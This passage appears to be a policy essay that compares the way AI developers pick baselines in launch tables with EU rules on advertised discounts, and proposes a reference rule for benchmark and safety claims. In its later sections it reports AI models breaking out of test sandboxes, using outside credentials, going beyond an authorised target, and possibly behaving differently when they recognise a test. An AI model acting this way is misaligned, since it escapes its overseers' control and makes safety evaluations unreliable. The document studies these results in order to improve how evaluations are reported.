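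The method could still help with baselines later. If an evaluator ran the old and new models in the same enclave, with the same prompts and limits, it could measure the gain under equal conditions on questions the developer had never seen. The evaluator could then reuse those questions for years as a fixed point of comparison across releases. Computing overhead wouldn't be an obstacle, since Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Larger models would also need many linked chips, whereas the pilot used one.

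### Official rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to test rigorously for serious risks, to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and in many cases to use independent evaluators. These commitments address the problem of developers testing a dangerous model poorly and reporting a reassuring score.

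The chapter also contains something close to a baseline rule. A developer can skip the independent evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In general, the reference must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must not exceed the reference's by more than a negligible margin, though the developer can disregard small increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. Requiring a full assessment should limit the drift that occurs when each release becomes the baseline for the next, but how much it does so depends largely on what counts as small.

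This rule sets how much testing a model needs. It doesn't specify which model a developer should compare the new one with in a launch table, or how to calculate an announced gain in ability or safety. No published study appears to have measured whether the Code has changed the comparisons developers make.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing automated benchmark tests, running them and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, so developers don't have to use a particular baseline, and the center doesn't check launch tables against it. The same is true of the international guidance from NAAIMES. Its advice to score every model in the same way would still remove one source of inflated gains if developers followed it.

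Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist. An auditor inside a company could see what no outside evaluator can, such as how many versions the developer tested and whether it ran the older model with the same tools. But whether the auditor looks at comparisons at all may depend on its contract with the company.

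## How the law on advertised discounts fixes the baseline

None of these norms requires an AI developer to calculate a gain from a particular baseline. Since 2022, shops in the European Union have had to follow such a rule for advertised discounts. Like a gain, a discount is a difference between two numbers, and the seller controls both. Customers can see today's price, but few remember what the shop charged three weeks ago. They depend on the seller for the reference price, from which the seller calculates the discount.

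A seller can make a discount look larger by raising the price shortly before cutting it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes a typical case in its *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967). A shop that normally sells a pen for $7.50 charges $10 for a few days, sells almost none, and then advertises the pen as cut from $10 to $7.50. The advertised discount is 25%, but $7.50 is just the usual price. A shop whose prices go up and down anyway can make a discount look larger just by truthfully quoting its highest recent price.

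Omnia Retail, which sells pricing software to shops, found this pattern in European prices around Amazon's Prime Day sale in 2025. The average price of the products it tracked rose from €142.78 to €148.28 in the two to three weeks before the sale, then fell to €142.77. The size of the discount depends heavily on the comparison date, since it is 3.7% from the raised price but only one cent from the earlier one. An average can't show whether any particular shop meant to mislead, and Omnia has a product to sell.

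### Why an earlier price matters to buyers

A $100 jacket can sell better with a sign saying it used to cost $200, partly because some people enjoy a bargain. *Discount Pricing* (Armstrong and Chen, 2017) gives two reasons why a rational buyer might also care about the earlier price.

In the first model, keen customers, who can judge quality, buy before casual customers, who can't. Keen customers pay a high price only for a good product, so casual customers take a high earlier price as a sign of quality. The second model describes a clearance sale. Later buyers suspect that an unsold item is poor, but less so if the first price was high, because even a decent item might not have sold at that price.

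In both models, a seller gains by exaggerating the first price if later buyers believe it. The table gives Armstrong and Chen's numerical examples for three situations: a ban on false claims, no ban with wary buyers who ignore the seller's claims, and no ban with trusting buyers who believe them. The total benefit, calculated here from their assumptions, is what the product is worth to those who buy it, minus the cost of making it.

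| Model and quantity | Ban | No ban, wary buyers | No ban, trusting buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: first price | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quality: later price | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Quality: total benefit | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clearance: first price | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Clearance: later price | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Clearance: total benefit | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

With trusting buyers and no ban, the seller in the quality model charges 0.50 throughout but advertises a false 50% discount by claiming that the first price was 1.00. Casual buyers pay twice what the product is worth to them. A ban helps because the seller can then use a high first price to attract later buyers only if it makes a product good enough to sell at that price. If q is quality, the total benefit is 0.75q − 0.5q², which rises from 0.25 to 0.28 as q goes from 0.50 to 0.75.

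In the clearance model, where the seller can't change the quality, a ban instead lowers total benefit. It gives the seller a reason to set a higher first price, p, so the item more often goes to the later buyer, who values it half as much. Total benefit is 0.5 − 0.25p², which falls as p rises. But the two buyers are still better off in total if the later one would otherwise have believed a false claim.

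A seller with wary customers should welcome a ban on false discounts, because it makes honest claims believable. Armstrong and Chen infer that a seller who opposes a ban thinks its customers are trusting. They also warn that a weakly enforced ban may be worse than none, since people who think the law protects them may stop doubting advertised discounts.

Both models have a single seller, so they leave out competition between shops. The ban they model requires only that the first price be true, whereas European law also determines which true price a seller may use.

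### The lowest price in 30 days

Article 6a was added to the European Union's *Directive 98/6/EC* (1998) in 2019 and has applied since May 2022. It requires anyone who announces a price reduction to state the "prior price", the lowest price they charged during a period of at least 30 days before the reduction. The shop with the pens would have to give $7.50 as its prior price unless it had charged at least $10 for 30 days, during which it would lose most of its sales. It also can't pick a day when its price was high, because the rule uses the lowest price.

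National governments can make exceptions for goods that spoil or expire quickly, and can set a shorter period for products that have been on sale for less than 30 days. They can also let a seller who cuts a price in stages keep the same reference price throughout. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, gives an example in its *Guidelines regarding price indications and comparisons*. A shop that cuts a €100 product to €90, then €80, then €70 may advertise 10%, 20% and then 30% off. Without the exception, it could advertise only 12.5% off at the last stage, because its lowest earlier price would be €80. The Dutch exception lasts at most three months and ends sooner if the price goes up.

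Article 6a applies only to goods, but according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), some countries appear to have extended their national versions to services.

### Aldi Süd's bananas

Article 6a requires the seller to state the prior price, but it doesn't expressly say that the seller must calculate the discount from it. The German supermarket chain Aldi Süd relied on this gap in October 2022, when it advertised organic bananas at €1.29 a kilo. *Price reductions under CJEU scrutiny*, an article by Polish lawyers published by In Principle, reports that the advert showed a crossed-out price of €1.69 and a reduction of 23%, with a line of text giving the lowest price in the last 30 days as €1.29. Aldi also advertised pineapples at €1.49 as a "price highlight", next to a crossed-out €1.69 and a 30-day low of €1.39.

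| Reference price | Bananas at €1.29 | Pineapples at €1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Last price before the offer (€1.69 for both) | 24% cheaper | 12% cheaper |
| Lowest price in 30 days (€1.29 and €1.39) | No change | 7% dearer |

All of these prices were accurate. The bananas had cost €1.69 since mid-September, except from 19 to 24 September, when Aldi sold them for €1.29. This price history comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg eV mod Aldi Süd Dienstleistungs SE & Co. OHG* (2024).

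A consumer association sued Aldi in Düsseldorf. The German court doubted the association's case because it read the directive as listing the information sellers must give, without regulating how they present it. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts.

The Court of Justice accepted that the wording of Article 6a didn't settle the question, so it looked at the purpose. The article exists to stop sellers from raising a price and then announcing a false reduction. If a mention of the 30-day low were enough, a seller could print the low and still advertise a reduction that didn't exist. The Court therefore ruled that a seller must base both percentages and slogans such as "price highlight" on the low. If L is the lowest price in the period and P is the new price,

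advertised reduction = (L − P) / L.

A price at or above L can't be advertised as reduced. Putting the right figure in small print doesn't make up for a headline based on a different one. AI developers often similarly disclose unequal test conditions in small print.

The rule prevents exaggeration partly by making some real savings impossible to advertise, and the result is harsh on Aldi, at least for the bananas. They had cost €1.69 on 24 of the 30 days before the offer, and their average price over that period was €1.61, so someone who bought them every week saved about 20% compared with the average. If Aldi had waited eight more days and kept the price at €1.69, the September offer would have dropped out of the 30-day period and the 23% would have been lawful. Under the Dutch exception for fresh food, Aldi could apparently have used €1.69 from the start. The law firm RPC, in *CJEU rules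 on pricing display strategies of Aldi Süd* (2024), points out that shops are now in an awkward position when a price is better than usual but not as good as a recent sale price.

### Looser tests in the US and Britain

The FTC's guides set no fixed period. An earlier price is acceptable if the seller genuinely offered the product at that price "on a regular basis for a reasonably substantial period of time". The seller need not have sold any units at that price, as long as it offered the product openly and in good faith. Aldi's €1.69 would probably have passed this test. The pen seller's $10 fails it because the seller charged that price for only a few days to create a bargain.

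This standard can allow for circumstances that a 30-day rule doesn't, but it also leaves more to argue about. A regulator has to decide how long is long enough and may have to work out what the seller intended. Armstrong and Chen (2017) cite an observation that the FTC had made few recent attempts to enforce its guides.

Britain's competition regulator has proposed numerical tests for advertised discounts in a case against the mattress seller Emma Sleep, which went to trial in June 2026. *When does a discount become deceptive?*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes two conditions. The shop must not offer the reduced price for longer than it offered the earlier price, and it must sell at least one unit at the earlier price for every two it sells at the reduced price.

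Oxera objects mainly to the sales condition, because compliance depends on how customers react. Suppose two shops each sell 1,000 units a month at £1,000 and then halve the price. The first passes if it sells 1,400 units in the next month, but the second fails if it sells 3,500, although both made the same cut from an equally genuine price. A rival's price cut could also change the result. A seller can't know in advance whether it will meet the condition, whereas it can calculate a 30-day low from its own records before it prints the advert.

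### Inspections and fines

Many online shops still get the reference price wrong. Consumer authorities from 13 countries tracked 16,000 products on 176 websites for a month around Black Friday 2022. They found breaches on at least 43% of the sites, according to *Consumer Protection*, an announcement by ICPEN, an international network of such authorities. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that authorities from 25 countries checked 314 traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales of 2025 and found that 30% had based discounts on the wrong price.

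The two inspections covered different sets of countries and traders. If both groups had been random samples of the same shops, the fall from 43% to 30% would be too large to put down to chance. Following prices for a month can also reveal increases before a sale that a single visit would miss, and the 2025 announcement mentions no such tracking. In 2022, some shops had had only a few months to adapt to the law, because more than half of EU countries completed their national versions only after the May 2022 starting date.

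The breach rate also depends on whether sites or discounts are counted. In 2022, 23% of the discounts announced for Black Friday were clearly in breach, well below the 43% figure for sites, because one site sells many products. Neither inspection measured how common inflated discounts were before the rule, so neither can show how much the rule reduced them.

Some of the largest recent penalties come from Poland. Omnia Retail reports that in January 2026 the Polish regulator fined Zalando and Temu a combined nearly 37 million zloty, or about €8.8 million. Zalando showed a 30-day price, but it was unreliable, and the company sometimes calculated the discount from a higher "regular" price. Temu often showed no 30-day price.

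In one complaint connected with the case, a customer bought shoes for 130 zloty. The next day the retailer advertised the same shoes at 255 zloty, about 20% below a claimed 30-day low of 319. The true low was at most 130 zloty, about half the advertised sale price. The regulator has since brought allegations against other retailers, including H&M. Polish law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for this kind of breach.

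### Higher prices on Amazon

The best evidence on the rule's economic effects comes from a study of Amazon by Reinhold Kesler and Alexander Rasch of the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics. DICE's *EU Discount Regulation Leads to Higher Prices*, the institute's summary, explains that they combined archived product pages with price data from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rule applied only in the first two countries, so the other two provide a comparison:

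effect = (change in the EU countries) − (change in the non-EU countries).

This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as a worldwide rise in costs.

Advertised discounts fell by about 16 percentage points, or roughly half. The number of actual price reductions fell by only about 10%, which suggests that much of the earlier discounting had existed mainly in the adverts. But average selling prices rose by 1 to 2%. Kesler and Rasch explain this with a model in which sellers compete through large advertised discounts. When the law restricts those discounts, cutting a price attracts fewer customers, so sellers cut prices less often.

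The effects were especially strong in France, where Amazon sellers had largely implemented the rule, and in product categories where discounts had mattered most. This makes it more likely that the rule caused the changes. However, the method assumes that prices in all four countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the rule took effect in 2022, when energy costs were rising much faster in Europe than in the United States. The study also covered only one website, so it can't show what happened in supermarkets.

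A price rise of 1 to 2% doesn't prove that customers are worse off overall. Average prices leave out the benefit to someone who is no longer misled by a false discount into buying an unwanted product, or who compares shops instead of trusting the first one. Still, the price rise has to be weighed against those benefits. Armstrong and Chen's models of a single seller could not capture this effect, because it comes from weaker competition between sellers.

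### Moving to other reference prices

Article 6a restricts what a seller may call a reduction from its own earlier price. It doesn't ban other comparisons, such as with the manufacturer's recommended price. Those fall under the EU's more general law on unfair commercial practices. EuroCommerce (2022), which represents retailers, stressed this distinction soon after the rule took effect and urged governments not to restrict other reference prices further.

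Sellers have used this freedom. The Dutch regulator ACM reports that stricter rules on "was" and "now" prices led to new forms of deception, including discounts from recommended prices. In the 2025 inspection, 34% of traders used price comparisons, and six in ten of those, or about a fifth of all traders checked, did not clearly explain where the reference price came from.

A recommended price can even disguise an increase. *Framing Price Increase as Discount* describes sellers who raise a price and introduce a list price at the same time. For example, a shop that charges €50 could raise the price to €55 and add a list price of €70. The new label would show a saving of 21%, although the price had risen by 10%.

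Courts have begun to stop sellers from using recommended prices as the baseline when the advert looks like a discount. Aldi Süd later advertised an energy drink at €0.99, again with a reduction of 23%, this time from a recommended price of €1.29. Particle News' *Court bars Aldi Süd's UVP percent-off ads citing 30-day price rule* reports that an appeal court in Düsseldorf found the advert misleading because the reduction wasn't based on the 30-day low, though the court allowed a further appeal. According to Omnia Retail, a Munich court also ruled against Amazon discounts based on recommended prices.

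The Dutch guidelines set more precise rules for recommended prices. A shop may print a recommended price, but it may not cross it out or calculate a percentage discount from it, because only the 30-day low can be used in that way. The shop must explain the recommended price in text that is always visible beside the figure, not behind an icon the customer has to click. It must also be able to show that other shops charge that price, so a manufacturer can't make a product look like a bargain by recommending a price nobody pays.

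## What a reference rule for AI reports would require

European discount law does not let sellers choose the baseline for a discount. No legislature or standards body has made a similar rule for AI reports, but such a rule would be easy to outline. It would need more clauses than Article 6a of the European law because a score, unlike a price, depends on test conditions.

1. A developer that announces a gain over a named model must calculate it from that model's reference score. This is its best documented score on the same version of the benchmark and within a stated limit on computation. The score must date from between the model's release and 14 days before the announcement.
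2. The developer's previous model and the strongest available rival must both appear beside the new model. The developer must rerun its own previous model under the new conditions.
3. The report must state the tuning budget and the test-time compute for every model.
4. Every percentage change must come with the two rates behind it.
5. For a safety claim, the reference is the comparator's lowest documented failure rate.
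6. A claim that a model adds little risk must measure the addition from a fixed date as well as from the latest models.

### How the clauses work

Article 6a uses the lowest earlier price because that gives the smallest discount. With scores, the smallest gain comes from the comparator's highest score. For a comparator B and a limit C on computation,

reference score = highest documented B(c) with computation(c) ≤ C.

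The headline gain is the new model's score minus this figure, and the new model is subject to the same limit. If an older model scored 60 at release but somebody has since published a 68 for it under richer conditions, a developer whose new model scores 72 can announce a gain of 4 points, not 12. If nobody has published the 68, the developer could still announce 12 under a rule based only on published scores. Reuel and colleagues found that second measurements are rare, so this would happen often. The duty to rerun the previous model partly fixes this problem and requires little from the developer except computing time.

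A documented score has to be an average over a stated number of runs. Otherwise one lucky run could raise the reference score so high that developers couldn't announce some real improvements.

A benchmark's name alone does not identify the version used. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to Artificial Analysis's accuracy figure for MATH-500, one of a family of tests. Their cards describe each score at five levels, from the family down to the scoring rule, and the clause would need to be about that precise.

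The size of one model's lead over another can depend on the limit on computation. OSWorld 2.0 gives models 108 long computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim, and ends each attempt after a fixed number of steps. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports scores on these tasks and includes one of Yutori's own models.

| Step limit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
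| 150 | 46.7 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
| 300 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.5 could batch its tool calls in these runs and Opus 4.7 couldn't, so GPT-5.5 could make more calls within the same step limit. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, puts the cost of a 500-step run at about $2,750 for GPT-5.5 and $3,870 for Opus 4.7. A developer should therefore state the cost as well as the number of steps.

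Pogorelec's article on Mythos 5.2 follows the clause on percentages. It reports a 10.2% relative increase in known vulnerabilities found alongside the two rates, 89.6% and 81.3%, so readers can work out that the gain is 8.3 points and that the share of missed vulnerabilities fell by 44%. OpenAI gave less information about GPT-6.1 Sol on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev had to derive the model's score of 70.5% from OpenAI's statement that it was 2.1 points below GPT-6 Astra.

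A safety claim needs to use the comparator's lowest failure rate as its reference, because a higher rate makes the reduction look larger. On OpenAI's internal test of safety during computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% alone and 4.3% with AutoReview, an added safeguard. Astra's rate was 2.4% alone and 1.8% with AutoReview. OpenAI paired the figures correctly, but a less careful developer could have compared Astra's 1.8% with Sol's 22.0% and claimed a 92% reduction. Measured from Sol's lowest rate, the reduction is 58%, or 2.5 percentage points. The reference also has to come from a set-up that people use, because a version that refuses every request would have a failure rate of zero.

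A marginal-risk claim needs a fixed starting date so that it includes the small increases from earlier releases. Mowshowitz describes one set of biology results for Mythos 5.2 as "a modest improvement all around". In that exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The estimate depends on which other tools the graders assume are available. If they include every earlier model, the figure could shrink from one release to the next even as AI's total contribution grows. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023 that Anthropic uses for comparison, removes that ambiguity.

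### The OSWorld and sandbox results under the rule

Claude Opus 5 has at least four published scores on OSWorld 2.0, all with partial credit.

| Opus 5's score | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|
| 75.4% | Anthropic, for the launch of Fable 5.1, probably with modified tasks and grading |
| 70.6% | Anthropic, as an average of five runs |
| 70.2% | The benchmark's authors, on the tasks that work offline |
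| 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |

This explains much of the conflict between the September launch tables. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading when it tested Fable 5.1. OpenAI rejects those modifications in a footnote, in favour of the official settings. Meta's 68.3% matches Snorkel's run. The next table compares the largest gain a developer could have calculated from the published scores with the gain from scores on the same version. No developer is known to have announced the larger figures.

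| Comparison | Largest possible gain | Gain under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 over Opus 5 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Astra over Opus 5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0 | 6.9 |

Anthropic could still announce that Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points on a modified OSWorld 2.0, assuming both scores come from the same modified test. The 66.1% that Steel.dev lists for Fable 5 comes from an earlier table, so to claim a gain over that model, Anthropic would need Fable 5's score on the modified tasks.

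OpenAI could announce both of its gains and add that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Its heading for these results, "The world's best computer use model", is harder to justify because OpenAI's table has no score for Fable 5.1 on any of the three computer-use tests. The 14-day cut-off would allow these gaps, since Fable 5.1 had come out only days earlier, but OpenAI would have to state which models the heading covers.

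The rule would have helped Google in one case and hurt it in another. Google's table for Gemini 3.8 Flash included the 75.4% score for Opus 5. Yutori lists Flash at 59.0%. If Google used the official tasks for Flash, the table made Flash look 5 to 7 points further behind Opus 5 than it was. Steel.dev reports that Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon was the best of three runs, and the rule would replace it with their average.

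Under this rule, Anthropic could report that Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios on the sandbox test, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. It could also report the 39% rate for Mythos 5, but not as the only comparison, and it would have to add the rate for Mythos 5.1, the direct predecessor. A headline claiming a reduction in sandbox-breaking would have to name Mythos 5 as the baseline.

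Even the 0.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 could be an effect of the model recognising the test. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at how often Anthropic's internal measurements linked a model's choices to an awareness of being tested. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Suppose the same shares applied to the sandbox scenarios, and a model never broke out when it recognised a test. The rates in unrecognised scenarios would then be

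3.1 / (1 − 0.43) = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 / (1 − 0.36) = 5.2% for Opus 5.5,

which reverses the order. Both assumptions are crude, but they show why a safety claim this small should come with recognition rates. The drop from 39% is far too large for recognition at these rates to explain.

### Where a score differs from a price

A shop sets its own prices and has a record of them, so nobody has to estimate what Aldi charged for bananas on 20 September. Opus 5's score, by contrast, depends on who ran the test and how. The rule can't remove that uncertainty, only require developers to state which score they used.

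The reference score may also come from a rival, which then has some control over what other companies can announce. A company could raise the reference for everyone else by publishing a score from a heavily tuned set-up or from a model trained on the test questions. Scores should therefore count only if their conditions are public and an outsider can rerun the model. OpenAI's December 2024 results for o3 would not count, because customers never got that version. According to Oxera, Britain's proposed sales test for discounts also depends on rivals.

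An old price drops out of the 30-day period, but a model's best score stays relevant for as long as people can use the model. Benchmarks change much faster than models go out of use. Steel.dev warns that the OSWorld 2.0 releases of 24 June and 8 August differ in both tasks and grading, so a June score was no longer a valid reference 45 days later. Official records may not keep up with such changes. Yutori noted in early September that the benchmark's official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June.

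Unlike a one-euro discount, which is worth one euro to every buyer, a 4-point gain on a benchmark has no fixed value, so a customer could still be unsure whether to switch even if the rule made the reported gain accurate. The rule might also have side effects. The 30-day rule seems to have raised prices slightly on Amazon. AI developers might publish fewer comparisons if they could no longer advertise large gains, which would leave readers with less information than they have now.

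### Ways around the rule

A new benchmark has no history, so its reference score is whatever the developer measures. For Astra's launch, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, and OpenAI gave no result for any rival. An incident involving the AI company Hugging Face prompted the test, which addresses a real danger, so it would be foolish to ban such results until other companies had used the test. The rule could instead require the developer to test the strongest rival or say that it hadn't, and to keep reporting the same test for later models.

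Scores from before and after a benchmark revision also aren't directly comparable. A developer that changes the tasks or grading could run one older model on both versions to show how much the revision alone changes a score.

Developers could also avoid numbers. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which no single score can prove or disprove. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-330/23* (2024) addresses this problem in European discount law by applying the 30-day low to slogans too. American courts are more tolerant. In 2000, an appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, on its own, an opinion and not a factual claim.

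Developers can also make improvement claims by quoting customers. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who found that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1, without giving the metrics. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. The FTC's endorsement guides already bar advertisers from using a customer to make claims they couldn't support if they made them directly, and the reference rule could adopt the same principle.

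The hardest evasion to prevent is leaving a comparison out. The reference rule wouldn't oblige a developer to report a disappointing benchmark, just as Article 6a doesn't oblige a shop to advertise a discount. Requiring developers to report every benchmark from their previous launch again, or say that they have dropped it, would partly solve this. The rule should not cover achievements reported without a comparison, such as Anthropic's announcement that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, because they have no baseline to inflate.

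### Comparative advertising, evidence and investment returns

European law already regulates adverts that identify a competitor. Directive 2006/114/EC requires them to compare material, relevant, verifiable and representative features objectively. In a 2017 case, the French chain Carrefour compared prices in its own hypermarkets with those in Intermarché's smaller supermarkets. The Court of Justice held that this could mislead shoppers unless the advert itself made the difference in stores clear. A launch table is open to the same objection if it compares a model run in its developer's harness with a rival run in a plain one.

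The directive therefore addresses unfair comparisons between competing products. Competitors can usually enforce it by suing, and a court can make the advertiser prove its figures. But it has no rule for which of a rival's several scores to use, and its conditions for comparisons don't apply when a developer mentions only its own older models.

In the United States, under a policy the FTC set out in 1984, advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The FTC applied this policy in 2025 to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general text had found the detector 53% accurate, and that its underlying model suited only academic writing. The FTC's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

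The FTC enforces this policy, and competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The requirement should catch a rival's score that the developer made up or never checked. It is less likely to catch an accurate 12-point gain over an old score, since the developer would have evidence for both numbers.

Investment law comes closest to fixing the baseline. In the United States, advisers who advertise the past performance of most kinds of portfolio must show returns over one, five and ten years with equal prominence, which makes it harder to pick a lucky period. Mutual funds must compare their returns with a broad market index in their annual reports. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules, tightened the definition of a broad index so that it must represent the overall market. A technology fund, for example, can add a technology index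 but can't use it alone.

The SEC has also acted against extrapolation. In 2023 it penalised the adviser Titan for advertising an annualised return of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would continue for a year. The same objection applies to an AI trend fitted to a few weeks of releases.

An AI counterpart to standard periods could require developers to report gains over their best models from six months, one year and two years earlier. A broad market index would be harder to adapt to AI. Investors set the share prices in a market index, but someone has to choose the tests in an AI index and will keep changing them. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's score on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 53 to 50 between two versions.

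### Who could enforce it

Conferences decide which research papers to publish, so they could enforce the rule for those papers but not for launch pages. Ritzert's software can already search for better published scores for a baseline, and an author could answer each warning before the paper is accepted. The software would still miss some outdated baselines.

Auditors can reach those and may also see private runs, but their current terms leave them far from enforcing a rule on the results table published at a model's launch. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, discloses the terms on which it assessed Mythos 5.2 before release. The agreement was unpaid. METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

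METR concluded, partly from what Anthropic had told it, that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch, and concern an early snapshot. To enforce a reference rule, an auditor would need the logs of every run and a copy of the launch table before publication. The developer could correct factual errors but shouldn't be able to edit the auditor's findings.

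Consumer agencies have stronger penalties. Oxera reports that since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of global turnover without going to court. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. Either agency might take years over a case, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

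Agencies lack the expertise to judge whether two harnesses are equally good, but any official can see when a report gives a percentage improvement without the underlying rates. It would make sense for agencies to enforce the rule's clauses on what developers must publish, and for auditors to check tuning budgets and unpublished runs.

### Costs, small laboratories and free speech

The main expense would be running other companies' models. Five runs each of three models on OSWorld 2.0 alone would cost roughly $41,000 to $58,000 at the prices Steel.dev gives for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A large developer could easily afford that, but many university groups couldn't.

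Oxera makes the related objection that the British sales test would restrict new and small firms more because they sell fewer units at full price. The reference rule could avoid much of this burden by letting small laboratories quote documented scores instead of testing rival models themselves. It could also help them, since a large developer would have to include a small laboratory's model in its comparison whenever that model was the strongest rival.

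In the United States, the First Amendment would limit the rule. The government may ban misleading adverts. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, it may also require advertisers to add factual, uncontroversial information to prevent deception, provided the burden isn't excessive. Requiring a developer to print a predecessor's score fits this fairly well. Banning a developer from printing an accurate 12-point gain would be harder to defend, because restrictions on truthful advertising must not go further than necessary. An American version might therefore have to let developers print any accurate gain, as long as they print the reference gain beside it with equal prominence.

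Research papers have stronger protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a false-advertising claim over a scientific article's conclusions about competing drugs for premature babies, because scientists could legitimately disagree about those conclusions. A government agency would probably face the same obstacle if it tried to regulate baselines in machine learning papers. Privately run conferences could make the whole rule a condition of publication, because they wouldn't face that obstacle.
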